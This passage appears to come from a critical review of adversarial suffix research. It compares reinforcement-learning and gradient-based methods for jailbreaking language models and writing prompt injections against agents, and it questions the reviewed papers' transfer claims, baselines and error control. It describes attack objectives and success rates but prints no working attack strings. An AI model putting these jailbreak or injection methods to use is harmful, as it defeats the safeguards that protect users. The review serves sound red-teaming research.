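|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → Qwen2 | −14 / +0.55 | −22 / +0.26 | −46 / +0.47 | −11 / +0.43 | −4 / +0.45 | −19 |
| Qwen2 → Phi | −31 / +0.12 | −15 / +0.10 | −46 / −0.22 | −2 / +0.09 | 0 / +0.11 | −19 |
| Qwen2 → TinyLlama | −13 / +0.22 | −7 / +0.23 | −13 / +0.19 | +7 / +0.95 | −3 / +1.36 | −6 |
| Phi → Qwen2 | −11 / +2.08 | −5 / +0.19 | −46 / +0.09 | 0 / +1.94 | −5 / +2.05 | −13 |
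| Phi → Phi | −30 / +0.36 | −15 / +0.15 | −46 / +0.06 | −3 / −0.02 | 0 / +0.40 | −19 |
| Phi → TinyLlama | −3 / −0.55 | 0 / +0.06 | −8 / −0.03 | +15 / +1.87 | −3 / −0.16 | 0 |
| TinyLlama → Qwen2 | −14 / +0.22 | −8 / −0.17 | −50 / +0.23 | −7 / −1.05 | −9 / −0.38 | −18 |
| TinyLlama → Phi | −3 / −0.52 | −14 / −0.55 | −43 / −0.45 | −16 / −0.54 | −3 / −1.61 | −16 |
| TinyLlama → TinyLlama | −28 / +0.23 | −15 / +0.22 | −46 / +0.13 | −3 / +0.19 | 0 / +0.17 | −18 |

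The suffixes carried over to other models, though unevenly. Averaged over all tasks and suffix lengths (four, six and ten tokens), they cut accuracy by 19 points on the source model and 13 points on the other two. Longer suffixes transferred better mainly from Qwen2 to TinyLlama, where the mean reduction rose from 6 points with four tokens to about 14 with six or ten.

This experiment includes no older method, so there is no direct test of the abstract's claim that the learned suffixes transfer more effectively than earlier triggers. Universal Triggers or AutoPrompt might have transferred better or worse to Phi and TinyLlama than the learned suffixes did.

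Accuracy and CalCE often give conflicting results. The suffix from TinyLlama lowered Phi's accuracy on all five tasks, but it also lowered CalCE on all five, which means the correct label became more likely. The suffix from Phi raised TinyLlama's CalCE on BoolQ by 1.87, as intended, but also raised its accuracy by 15 points. CalCE fell instead of rising in 12 of the 30 cells where the source and target models differ. Where CalCE rises and accuracy barely changes, the paper describes a tilt in the model's decision boundary, but the model could equally have become less likely to use label words.

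The suffix trained on Phi also raised CalCE on Qwen2 by 1.27 on average, about three times as much as the suffix trained on Qwen2 itself. The search on Qwen2 therefore ended far from the best available value of its main objective, CalCE, unless the fluency penalty ruled out such suffixes.

### Weak baselines and missing error bars

Before any attack, accuracy was 53% or lower in six of the 15 combinations of model and task.

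| Task | Qwen2-1.5B | Phi-1.5 | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89% | 70% | 50% |
| RTE | 83% | 52% | 53% |
| MRPC | 74% | 70% | 70% |
| BoolQ | 70% | 69% | 52% |
| PIQA | 65% | 50% | 53% |

A model that is already guessing has little accuracy to lose, which helps explain why PIQA accuracy hardly changed on Phi and TinyLlama. Some of the large reductions are puzzling for the same reason. TinyLlama's own suffixes lowered its accuracy on SST-2 by up to 31 points, from 50% to 19%. Giving the same answer to every review would leave accuracy near 50% on a balanced sample. To reach 19%, the model would have to get most reviews wrong, or the sample would have to be very unbalanced.

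The paper reports no sample sizes, repeated runs or margins of error. With 128 test examples, an accuracy near 50% would have a 95% margin of about ±9 points, larger than many of the changes in the table. Reinforcement learning results can also vary with randomness in training, and one suffix per setting isn't enough to measure that variation. The SST-2 results for the six-token suffix from TinyLlama may include a copying error, because they are identical on Phi and TinyLlama (−31 points and +0.54), while the four- and ten-token suffixes cut Phi's accuracy by only 3 points.

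### Why 46 points keeps coming up

Of the 27 accuracy changes on MRPC, 13 are exactly −46 points. These 13 come from different suffix lengths, source models and target models, so it would be surprising if each suffix had independently caused errors on the same share of examples.

More likely, the suffix makes the model give the same answer to every input. In a sample where 73% of sentence pairs are paraphrases, a model that always answers "yes" is right 73% of the time. If a suffix makes it always answer "no", its accuracy falls by 46 points to 27%, even though it wasn't distinguishing between the pairs before the attack either.

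This is an inference, since the paper doesn't report how often the models gave each answer. The paper also reports a baseline of 70% for Phi and TinyLlama, not 73%, although it may have measured the baseline on a different sample.

The reward would encourage this kind of suffix. Pushing a model towards "no" raises the loss on every paraphrase and lowers it on every other pair. When most pairs are paraphrases, the average loss can rise considerably even though the suffix has nothing to do with paraphrasing. Such a suffix could also transfer easily, because many small models are biased towards one answer and that bias is easy to shift. If the new bias matches the more common answer, accuracy rises, which may have happened with TinyLlama on BoolQ.

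An attack that only changes which label the model prefers still succeeds, but its effect may be easier to repair than a loss of understanding. In *Calibrate Before Use*, reordering the examples in the prompt moved a GPT-3 model's accuracy on SST-2 between 54% and 93%. For one biased prompt, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found that the model could reach 94% if it answered "Positive" only when that label's probability was above 68%, instead of 50%. Its probabilities therefore still separated most positive examples from negative ones. Adjusting the threshold in the same way with an adversarial suffix in the prompt would show whether the suffix had changed more than the model's preference.

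### The same objective with gradients

Like the reinforcement-learning paper, the Gumbel-Softmax paper maximises CalCE summed over label surfaces, with an entropy bonus and a fluency penalty. It trains suffixes of four, six or ten tokens on batches of 32 examples from the same five tasks. The main difference is that the Gumbel-Softmax paper uses the model's gradients to adjust a blend of tokens at each position. It also bans label words, non-English characters and control symbols from the suffix, a restriction the reinforcement-learning paper doesn't mention.

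At the end, the program takes the highest-scoring token at each position. The gap between the blend and the real tokens may be large, because the temperature falls only from 1.0 to 0.9. Even at 0.9, without noise, two tokens with scores of 1 and 0 have weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. The search therefore optimises fairly mixed blends, then tests a suffix of single tokens that it may never have tried.

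The published results use Qwen2-1.5B as the source model. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the four-token suffix. Each cell gives the change for a prompt with no worked examples, then for a prompt with four.

| Target | SST-2 | RTE | MRPC | BoolQ | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 (source) | −17.2 / −29.8 | −5.5 / −17.9 | −28.1 / −37.3 | −16.4 / −29.8 | −6.3 / −8.3 |
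| Phi | −28.9 / −23.8 | −14.1 / −3.6 | −45.3 / 0.0 | −0.8 / −7.9 | −0.8 / −0.8 |
| TinyLlama | −2.3 / −7.1 | −9.4 / −5.2 | −40.6 / −38.5 | −14.1 / −7.1 | −3.1 / −2.8 |

When the prompt contained no worked examples, a suffix found using gradients lowered accuracy on every task and every model. On Qwen2, four-token suffixes lowered accuracy by a mean of 15 points, while suffixes of six or ten tokens lowered it by about 10.

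Soor and colleagues conclude that worked examples in the prompt partly protect a model. With these examples, the mean reduction shrank from 18 points to 7 on Phi, but the reduction grew on all five tasks on Qwen2. The results with worked examples may also contain an error, because the reductions for SST-2 and BoolQ are identical at all three suffix lengths on both Qwen2 and TinyLlama.

The paper's second measure is hard to interpret. The paper defines it as the log-probability of the correct label after calibration, which should fall when an attack works, but later treats an increase as a success. Most of the values without worked examples are increases. The printed training loss has a similar problem, because minimising it would lower CalCE and so help the model. These may just be sign errors, but they leave accuracy as the only measure that is safe to compare.

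Repeated values appear here too, and they fit the single-answer explanation more closely. All the accuracy changes without worked examples are multiples of 1/128, which suggests a sample of 128. If 93 of 128 sentence pairs were paraphrases, switching from "yes" to "no" on every pair would lower accuracy by 58/128, or 45.3 points. Phi's accuracy fell by that amount at all three suffix lengths. On RTE, it fell from 57% to 43% at every length, as it would if Phi switched from always giving one answer to always giving the other. The multiples also cast some doubt on the error control. Soor and colleagues describe three trials per experiment, but an average of three different results would usually fall between multiples of 1/128.

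### A transfer test that includes the older methods

Unlike the reinforcement-learning paper, the Gumbel-Softmax paper tests earlier methods on new models. It compares its own four-token suffixes with those from Universal Triggers, AutoPrompt and soft prompt tuning, which learns embeddings freely and then replaces them with the nearest tokens. Each method trained one suffix on all five tasks with Qwen2-1.5B. The table shows the mean change in accuracy across the tasks, in percentage points.

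| Target | Worked examples | Universal Triggers | AutoPrompt | Soft prompt | Gumbel-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 (source) | 0 | −1.6 | −1.2 | −1.6 | −14.7 |
| Qwen2 (source) | 4 | −8.8 | −2.0 | −3.6 | −24.6 |
| Phi | 0 | −1.4 | −4.2 | −1.4 | −18.0 |
| Phi | 4 | −3.4 | −7.0 | −5.4 | −7.2 |
| TinyLlama | 0 | −2.8 | −4.8 | −5.2 | −13.9 |
| TinyLlama | 4 | −8.8 | −8.6 | −9.0 | −12.1 |

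When the prompt has no worked examples, the new method does far better than the older ones on all three models. The older methods also serve as a rough control. Their suffixes were gibberish too but barely affected MRPC, so adding four odd tokens to the prompt doesn't by itself explain the 45-point reduction on Phi. A set of random suffixes would be a better control, but neither paper includes one.

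When the prompt includes four worked examples, the lead on new models depends on the MRPC task. Without MRPC, the mean reduction on Phi and TinyLlama is 7.3 points for Gumbel-Softmax, 8.8 for AutoPrompt, 8.0 for soft prompts and 6.6 for Universal Triggers.

Soor and colleagues may also have used weak versions of the older methods. They say their Universal Triggers baseline moves along the gradient and picks the nearest tokens, an approach that Wallace and colleagues had found slower than the search they adopted. When describing this baseline and AutoPrompt, Soor and colleagues don't mention testing candidates on the true loss, as both original methods did.

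How a method is implemented can affect results more than which method is used. Two papers tested Universal Triggers on Qwen2-1.5B with the same tasks, four-token suffixes and no worked examples. The triggers cut accuracy by an average of 13.4 points in the reinforcement-learning paper and 1.6 points in the Gumbel-Softmax paper. That difference of about 12 points is twice reinforcement learning's lead over Universal Triggers.

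### Objective or search method

The table compares the two new methods using the suffixes each found on Qwen2-1.5B. It shows the change in accuracy without worked examples, averaged over five tasks and three suffix lengths.

| Method | Qwen2 (source) | Phi | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | −20.3 | −19.7 | −11.6 |
| Gumbel-Softmax | −11.8 | −19.2 | −11.8 |

The suffixes learned by reinforcement learning were more effective against the source model than the Gumbel-Softmax suffixes, but the two kinds were almost equally effective against the other two models. If using gradients made suffixes specific to their source model, the Gumbel-Softmax suffixes should have done worse on those two models.

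The comparison is loose, because the experiments probably used different samples and only one of them clearly banned label words. The results on Phi may also match closely because both methods seem to have made it give the same answer to every example on some tasks. Once a suffix has done that, a better search can't lower accuracy much further.

The features the two methods share may better explain their transfer. Both reward any loss of confidence in the correct label, and both train on five tasks at once. The older methods in the Gumbel-Softmax paper also trained on all five tasks and achieved little, so mixing tasks was not enough by itself. But those methods differed from the new one in both objective and search. Running Universal Triggers with candidate testing on the CalCE objective, then trying its suffixes on Phi and TinyLlama, would separate the effect of the objective from that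 of the search.

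## Other comparisons of reward-based and gradient-based attacks

Neither of Soor and colleagues' papers compares suffixes learned by reinforcement learning with gradient-based ones on a new model. Other researchers have compared reward-based and gradient-based attacks, but they use "reinforcement learning" to mean several different procedures. The calibrated suffix policy learns a probability distribution over tokens and returns one suffix. Other methods train a language model to write attacks. Others keep the gradient search and use a reward as its objective, without training an attacker.

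### RLPrompt

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPrompt*, used reinforcement learning to find prompts that make a model more accurate. Their policy is a small language model, distilGPT-2, with one trainable layer added and everything else frozen. It writes a prompt of a few tokens, and each choice depends on the tokens before it:

$$\pi(z)=\prod_{k}\pi(z_k\mid z_1,\dots,z_{k-1})$$

Unlike RLPrompt, the calibrated suffix policy chooses each token independently. After training, RLPrompt keeps the best prompt and discards the added layer, so it trains a language model but produces a fixed text, like a universal trigger.

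For classification, the reward is based on the gap between the correct label's probability and that of the most likely wrong label. The program multiplies the gap by a larger number when the prediction is correct. Deng and colleagues chose this design because a policy rewarded only for the correct label's probability may find prompts that make one label very likely whatever the input. Predicting the same label for every input probably also explains the repeated 46-point reductions on MRPC.

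Deng and colleagues compared RLPrompt with AutoPrompt on seven classification datasets, using RoBERTa-large and 16 training examples per class. RLPrompt's five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy, hand-written prompts 68.6% and AutoPrompt 56.7%. The lead over AutoPrompt may depend on the small training sets. AutoPrompt scored 75.0% on film reviews in this comparison, but Shin and colleagues reported 91.4% with RoBERTa, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that AutoPrompt has had some success with more data. The two methods also had different objectives, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the search method.

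Deng and colleagues also tested how well two-token prompts transferred between seven models from the RoBERTa and GPT-2 families. On film reviews, accuracy averaged 82.9% on the model each prompt was found on and 76.4% on the other six. Individual transfers ranged from 59.3% to 90.5%, where guessing would score about 50%. These gibberish prompts carried over, but Deng and colleagues didn't test AutoPrompt prompts, which might have carried over equally well, or measure each model's accuracy with no prompt.

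Restricting the policy to fluent prompts lowered the content-preservation score from 72.1 to 52.4 on a task that asked GPT-2-xl to rewrite reviews in the opposite sentiment. Deng and colleagues didn't test whether the fluent prompts transferred better.

### Retraining the generator on the target

Bahrami Karkevandi, Vishwamitra and Najafirad (2024), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Unlock the Hidden Dangers in Aligned Large Language Models?*, adapted RLPrompt to jailbreaks. They ran GCG on Vicuna-7B to get one trigger for each of 100 AdvBench instructions, then trained a layer added to distilGPT-2 to imitate those triggers. They trained the layer for another 10,000 steps with rewards based on the responses of a new model, Mistral-7B. The reward measured how close in meaning each response was to an agreeable opening sentence, so this stage requires Mistral's text output but not its weights.

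| Method | Mistral, 100 training instructions (%) | Mistral, 400 new instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GCG on Vicuna, one trigger per instruction | 51 | not applicable |
| GCG on Vicuna, one trigger for all | 88 | 87 |
| Generator retrained on Mistral | 93 | 91 |

Bahrami Karkevandi and colleagues say their method makes triggers more transferable, but only the 87% is a transfer rate. Mistral supplied the reward at every step of the second stage, so the 91% is the success rate of a black-box attack on Mistral that started from another model's triggers. To measure how well the new triggers transfer, they would have had to stop training and try them on a third model.

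The gain is also small given the extra access to Mistral, which GCG did not query. On new instructions, it is about 16 more successes out of 400, roughly the margin of error for the difference between two such rates. With 10,000 responses from Mistral, an attacker could have tried all 100 individual Vicuna triggers on all 100 training instructions and kept the best. This could well have closed the gap, since Huang and colleagues greatly improved transfer to the same version of Mistral by choosing the best of 50 suffixes.

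Bahrami Karkevandi and colleagues counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success and didn't report how often Mistral complied without a trigger. They tested only one target model.

### Language models trained to write injections

*Learning to Inject*, whose suffixes lowered GPT-4o-mini's performance on users' own tasks, trains a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to write suffixes for prompt injections. The main difficulty is that nearly every early attempt fails. The training algorithm samples eight suffixes at a time and scores each against the others:

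$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If all eight suffixes fail, they all earn zero, so the reward doesn't distinguish them. *Learning to Inject* therefore adds a second score. GPT-4o-mini compares each suffix with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is more likely to succeed. If four failed suffixes get estimates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages are about −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3. The policy can then learn from failures if GPT-4o-mini's estimates are reasonably accurate.

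On the 80 task pairs that Hofer and colleagues used, the method succeeded on 42.5% with Qwen3-4B and 35.0% with Gemma3-4B. GCG scored 23.0% and 20.2%. This is the most direct comparison of a reward-trained attacker with GCG, but it has several problems:

- The GCG figures come from Hofer and colleagues, who counted the share of individual tries that succeeded. *Learning to Inject* stops when it finds a suffix that works and tries up to 260 per pair, so it appears to count a pair as a success if any of them worked.
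- GCG aimed for an announcement that the agent would do the attacker's task, while the reward depended on whether the agent actually did it.
- The suffixes follow a readable instruction, and the paper is inconsistent about which one. Its main text names a plain instruction, but its appendix prints a more persuasive message that claims to come from the user.

Evolutionary search, which uses neither gradients nor reinforcement learning, did almost as well, with 40.0% on Qwen3-4B and 35.0% on Gemma3-4B. Hofer and colleagues' universal version of TAP, which involves no training, did slightly better than both on Qwen3-4B when GPT-5 wrote the injections.

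*Learning to Inject* has better evidence for reinforcement learning in its tests on GPT-5-nano, which don't involve gradients. These tests used banking tasks from AgentDojo and allowed every method 260 queries per pair.

| Method | ASR on GPT-5-nano (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained writer, with GPT-4o-mini's comparisons | 36.6 |
| Trained writer, without the comparisons | 25.0 |
| Untrained writer, with the comparisons | 19.4 |
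| Untrained writer, without the comparisons | 17.4 |
| Random token changes, same reward | 16.0 |
| Evolutionary search, same writer and judge | 13.9 |

With the same reward, training the writer nearly doubled the success rate. Training mattered much less on GPT-4.1-nano, an easier target, where the full method scored 97.7% and an untrained writer without the comparisons scored 90.5%. On the full benchmark, the trained writer beat random token changes on every model tested, by between 3 points (GPT-4.1-nano) and 24 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash). Reinforcement learning therefore seems to work better than random changes when successes are rare. But in all these tests, the method could query the model it was attacking.

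### Transfer tests without gradients

In its transfer tests, *Learning to Inject* compares its method only with RL-Hammer, another attacker trained by reinforcement learning. RL-Hammer trained on 114 banking tasks with 3,900 queries, and it writes a new injection for each task. *Learning to Inject* took suffixes from five banking tasks, with at most 260 queries each, and reused them unchanged. Both methods trained on GPT-5-nano. The table shows success rates on eight task pairs from all four parts of AgentDojo.

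| Target | *Learning to Inject* (%) | RL-Hammer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (source) | 10.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.0 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.0 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.8 | 0.0 |

The suffixes worked far better on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash than on their source model, probably because those models are easier to attack. The readable message in front of the suffix may also explain some of the success. On the full benchmark, that kind of message succeeded without any suffix on 23.6% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 22.9% with GPT-4o-mini. The choice of tasks matters too. In a second test, with 16 banking tasks and a single attacker goal, the suffixes succeeded only 1.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

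Both methods use reinforcement learning, so their results can't show whether triggers found that way transfer better than GCG triggers. Hofer and colleagues report transfer results for GCG, but these can't be compared directly with the reinforcement learning results because they used a different source model, mostly different targets and different task pairs.

Newer work also trains attackers against the target model. *Heads of Security* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, uses RL-Hammer to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as an attacker on 310 cases and tests it on 100 others. It trains separate attackers against the open model GPT-OSS-20B and the commercial model GPT-5.6 Luna. Testing an attacker on the model it was trained against measures transfer to new inputs, but not to new models.

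### A reward inside a gradient search

An attacker can also use a reward without giving up gradients. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, do this by replacing GCG's fixed opening as the target. In one of their examples, GCG raised the probability of the opening above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, yet the rest of the response was harmless. Their objective scores whole responses instead. If $R(y)$ is a judge model's score for response $y$, the search looks for

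$$\max_t\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x,t)}\left[R(y)\right]$$

With a well-calibrated judge, this is the probability that the model gives a harmful response. A small change to the trigger can change which words the model produces, so the search can't simply follow the judge's score back through the text. REINFORCE, a standard method in reinforcement learning, avoids this by using the gradient of each sampled response's log-probability:

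$$\sum_i\left(R(y_i)-b_i\right)\nabla\log p(y_i\mid x,t)$$

Here $b_i$ is the average reward of the other responses. Suppose three responses score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Their weights are $0.9-0.1=0.8$, $0.1-0.5=-0.4$ and $-0.4$. The attack therefore searches for a prompt that makes the first response more likely and the other two less likely. In reinforcement-learning terms, the policy is the attacked model, and the attacker can change only its prompt.

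At the start of an attack, a well-trained model rarely produces a harmful response, so random samples would provide little guidance. Geisler and colleagues therefore use four responses: the usual fixed opening, a random response, the response made by always choosing the most likely token, and the most likely harmful response found so far. On Llama 3 8B, GCG succeeded on 35% of requests with the fixed opening alone. Adding a random response made little difference, but also adding the harmful response raised the rate to 56%, and using all four raised it to 73%.

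They tested the objective with GCG and with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD adjusts a blend of tokens at each position, moves the result back to a valid blend after each step, and converts it to real tokens for testing. The table shows success rates on 200 requests, first with the fixed opening and then with the reward.

| Model | GCG (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 → 88 | 56 → 82 |
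| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 → 87 | 54 → 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 → 56 | 17 → 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 → 73 | 57 → 69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 → 95 | 87 → 94 |

The reward helped both searches on every model, by an average of 25 points for GCG and 16 for PGD. Against a version of Llama 3 trained to interrupt its own harmful responses, the reward raised GCG's success rate from 2% to 23%. The rate reached 50% when the search began from harmful responses that the undefended model had given, although this test included only requests on which the earlier attack had worked.

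The GCG results could be somewhat inflated because the same judge supplied the reward and scored the final responses, so the search could have exploited that judge's mistakes. For PGD, Geisler and colleagues used a different judge during the search and the gains remained, so exploiting one judge is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Each round also takes more computation with the reward because the model has to generate responses, but on Llama 3 the new objective still outperformed ordinary GCG for most running times.

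Geisler and colleagues also tested how token swaps are proposed separately from how they are chosen. Gradient-based swaps did better than random ones under either objective. But random swaps chosen by reward beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. Swaps proposed using the gradient of the fixed-opening objective also worked well, as long as they were chosen by reward. On Llama 3, the objective used to choose swaps mattered more than the method used to propose them. The full version of RAILS similarly gained from judging complete responses.

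The main experiments don't test whether triggers transfer to other models. The new objective removes one possible obstacle to transfer, the fixed opening that only some models use. But it also steers the search towards responses that the source model is likely to give, which could tie a trigger more closely to that model.

### Sampling suffixes without a reward

*SALSA* (Rajput et al., 2026) also learns a distribution over suffixes, but fits it to suffixes that GCG has already found. Rajput and colleagues collected 1,686 suffixes from Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and used them to train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each suffix into a set of numbers and learns to rebuild it. Feeding random numbers into the rebuilding half of the network produces a new suffix. The network learns by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, because no reward from a model guides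 its training.

They tested the suffixes on 100 AdvBench requests not used to make the training suffixes, and on models outside the training set. For comparison, they ran GCG on Llama-2-13B and used AmpleGCG-Plus, a language model trained on GCG suffixes to write new ones for a given request. SALSA and AmpleGCG-Plus had 100 tries per request, and a request counted as a success if any try worked.

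| Target | GCG (%) | AmpleGCG-Plus (%) | SALSA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 22 | 99 | 96 |
| Vicuna-7B | 21 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 43 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | not reported | 98 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | not reported | 1 or 22 | 45 |

The extra tries explain most of SALSA's lead over GCG. With one suffix per request, SALSA succeeded on only 5% of requests to Llama-2-13B, while GCG, which had the advantage of searching on that model, succeeded on 22%. If every try had an independent 5% chance, 25 tries would succeed 72% of the time and 100 tries 99%. The measured rates were 73% and 96%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that repeated tries can get past a model's safeguards even with no suffix.

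SALSA's suffixes carried over to new kinds of request. On a second collection, which dealt more with manipulation and fraud, SALSA succeeded on 85% of requests with Llama-2-13B according to one judge and 97% according to another, again with 100 tries per request.

The GPT-4o results are more informative because both generators had 100 tries. AmpleGCG-Plus scored 1% when its training suffixes came from Llama-2-13B and 22% when they also came from Vicuna and Guanaco. The method was the same, so the 21-point gain came from changing the source models. SALSA scored another 23 points higher, which could be due to its generator or to its own set of source models. Rajput and colleagues credit the source models.

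They also give a mathematical argument for sampling. If $J(s)$ is the share of requests on which suffix $s$ works, the average of $J$ over generated suffixes differs from its average over the training suffixes by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. A generator that closely copies GCG's suffixes will therefore work about as well as those suffixes, but the argument gives no reason to expect it to work better. The main comparisons omit the obvious alternative of trying 100 suffixes drawn at random from the original 1,686.

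### Which conditions the comparisons held equal

The table lists the conditions that could explain a difference between two methods. "Access" means access to the model under attack. The last column shows whether the comparison used a target that neither method had used in its search or training.

| Comparison | Search | Objective | Readability | Training data | Access | New target for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
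| RLPrompt and AutoPrompt | Different | Different | Unrestricted | Same | Outputs or gradients | No |
| Retrained generator and GCG on Mistral | Different | Different | Not controlled | Same instructions, plus GCG's triggers | Queries or none | No |
| *Learning to Inject* and GCG | Different | Different | Not controlled | Same task pairs | Outputs or weights | No |
| *Learning to Inject* and random token changes | Different | Same | Not controlled | Same task pairs | Same | No |
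| GCG with a reward and with a fixed opening | Same | Different | Unrestricted | Same requests | Same, plus a judge | No |
| SALSA and GCG | Different | Different | Unrestricted | Different | None, except GCG on Llama-2-13B | Yes, on Vicuna and Mistral |
| SALSA and AmpleGCG-Plus on GPT-4o | Different generators | Both imitate suffixes | Unrestricted | Different | Same | Yes |

In the table, only the SALSA comparisons used a target new to both methods, and SALSA doesn't use reinforcement learning. The comparison of *Learning to Inject* with RL-Hammer also used new targets, but both methods use reinforcement learning, so it isn't evidence about gradient search.
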